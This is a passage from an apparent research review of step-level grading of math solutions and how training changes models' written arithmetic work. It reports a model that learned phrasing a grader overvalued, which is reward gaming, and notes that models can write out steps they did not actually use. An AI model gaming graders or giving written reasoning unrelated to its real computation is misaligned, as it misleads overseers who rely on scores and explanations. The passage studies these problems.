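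The picture changed after training. The small model's solutions to new problems scored 0.641 on the Skywork grader, up from 0.246 before training. When the researchers reworded them without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on wording was therefore

*(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43%*

Rewording ordinary solutions had barely lowered their scores, so the model had apparently learned in training to use phrases that this grader overvalued. The other 57% could have come from wrong mathematics that the grader also overvalued. It isn't evidence of better reasoning, since the model still solved almost none of its training problems.

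Graders also miss errors in solutions from models that nobody has trained to fool them. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) shows a grader giving a score of 0.973 to a step that requires *x* to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. In an example from Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each a different color. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob moves one back. The solution counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one per color. There are ten, because Bob can return either of the two balls of the color Alice moved. The grader accepted the mistake, as many people would.

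*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to the training labels. A wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error. In Lightman and colleagues' data, 14% of the solutions ended in the right answer, but 73% of the labeled steps were correct. A grader that learns from such data can become too likely to approve a step that looks normal.

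### Addition at three stages of training

Studies of step rewards mostly measure text and answers. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, also looked inside a model, Olmo 3 7B, as its training progressed. After its initial training on text, the model learned from example responses in an imitation stage, then from comparisons of better and worse responses in a preference stage, and finally from rewards for answers that a program could check.

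Dalton gave a checkpoint from each stage sums with two, four or six digits, once asking for only the answer and once for written steps:

| Stage | Answer only | With written steps | Problems compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 79.1% | 84.1% | 383 |
| Preference | 83.3% | 80.8% | 312 |
| Final | 86.9% | 93.1% | 291 |

Only the final checkpoint's gain from writing was too large to explain easily by chance, and that gain was not reliably larger than the imitation checkpoint's. The comparison also leaves out problems that a model did not finish. The final checkpoint often kept writing on long sums without reaching an answer, so 93.1% overstates its performance.

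Dalton then swapped the written work between checkpoints. On 77 problems, steps from the final checkpoint led to more right answers than steps from the other two, whichever checkpoint read them. In a separate test with 100 easier sums, the results were:

| Checkpoint giving the answer | After the imitation checkpoint's steps | After the final checkpoint's steps | Without steps |
|---|---|---|---|
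| Imitation | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| Final | 91% | 95% | 98% |

These figures closely follow the quality of the steps, since 90 of the imitation checkpoint's solutions and 97 of the final checkpoint's ended in the right answer. The readers may simply have copied a result from the text. Both readers did best with no written work, so on these sums the final checkpoint's steps were better mainly in that they hurt the readers' performance less.

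The written solutions affected the answers. On ten problems, both checkpoints could answer correctly without a written solution, but the imitation checkpoint had written a wrong one. When given that solution, the imitation checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final checkpoint did so on seven.

To find out whether the internal calculation had changed, Dalton trained probes to identify carries from the activity of the imitation and final checkpoints. At the end of the question, the probes identified the carry into a column with an average accuracy of 71% for the imitation checkpoint and 74% for the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written steps, accuracy fell to 57% and 61%. The results were similar for both checkpoints, but the probes detected little during the written steps, where a carry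 should matter most.

A probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, so Dalton also tried to change the carries. If a model adds 36+59 by carrying, changing the carry into the tens column from 1 to 0 should turn 95 into 85. Dalton chose sums in which a changed carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer.

One method learned which part of the model's activity to swap between two problems with opposite carries. The swap produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 pairs (1.6%) for the imitation checkpoint and 8 of 64 (12.5%) for the final checkpoint. Copying the activity over eight tokens never produced the predicted answer, and pushing the activity in the direction the probes found did no better than pushing it in random directions.

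The interventions may have failed because the models don't add by carrying, because they spread the carry over many places, or because the interventions targeted the wrong places. The rise from one pair to eight is not evidence that the final stage taught the model to carry, because the method failed on most pairs at both stages.

Dalton had more success with carries in the written steps. In one experiment, the models read a fixed solution while Dalton hid one statement at a time from the later text. Hiding a statement that used a carry changed the predictions of the preference and final checkpoints more than those of the imitation checkpoint. Yet the preference checkpoint scored 80.8% with written steps and 83.3% without them, so a model can be sensitive to its written work without using it well.

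In another experiment, the models continued from steps that the final checkpoint had begun. Hiding only the statement that used a carry did little more harm than hiding a random one, probably because the line before it often gave the same carry. Hiding both lines did much more damage:

| Stage | Right answers, nothing hidden | Two random statements hidden | Both carry statements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
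| Imitation | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| Preference | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

By this measure, the imitation checkpoint depended on the carry statements as much as the final one did. Dalton's main measure, whether the digit in the relevant column changed, showed a clear effect only for the final checkpoint. The evidence that the model came to depend more on written carries is therefore mixed. Hiding the carries also changed other digits, and the differences between stages were weaker for borrowing in subtraction.

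Dalton also interrupted the models' written work and asked for an answer. The models could often answer correctly before writing anything, did much worse partway through, and recovered near the end. This complicates tests that cut a chain of thought short, because a wrong answer after an early cut may mean that the half-finished work interfered with the model's answer, rather than that the model needed the missing steps.

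This is indirect evidence about grading, because the final stage rewarded answers, not steps, and each stage used different training data. The study suggests that a model's written work can become more useful without anyone grading it, but it can't show what grading the steps would have added.

### Better steps and the method behind them

In experiments, rewarding written work clearly changed what models wrote. Mang and colleagues' model made fewer unexplained jumps, while Tiwari and colleagues' model stopped writing any mathematics. Answers became more accurate with well-designed rewards for whole solutions, but accuracy fell to zero with a grader that only looked for mistakes.

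Better steps can also make written work more useful to whoever checks it. Uesato and colleagues let their models skip the 30% of problems on which the grader was least confident. This cut wrong answers about fivefold for models trained to imitate human solutions, compared with threefold for the model rewarded only for its answers. Sound steps may make it easier to tell which answers to trust, but the researchers did not establish that this explains the difference.

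None of this shows that the reward changed how a model calculates. A model that adds 36+59 by estimating the sum and looking up its last digit can earn full marks for writing out the school method, and a model that remembers an answer can write the missing steps. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that step rewards rule out shortcuts, because they constrain every step instead of only the result. That is plausible for shortcuts that leave a gap in the text, but not when a model writes out steps it didn't use.

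Researchers could test this by training two copies of one checkpoint on the same sums, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other for both correct answers and correct written carries. They could then change the written "carry 1" to "carry 0" in 36+59, and repeat the test with many other sums. A copy that answers 85 is using the written carry. If both copies still answer 95, they may have ignored the change or corrected it, so the researchers would also have to trace the internal calculation. If both copies calculate the sum the same way, the reward for carries would have changed only the written steps.
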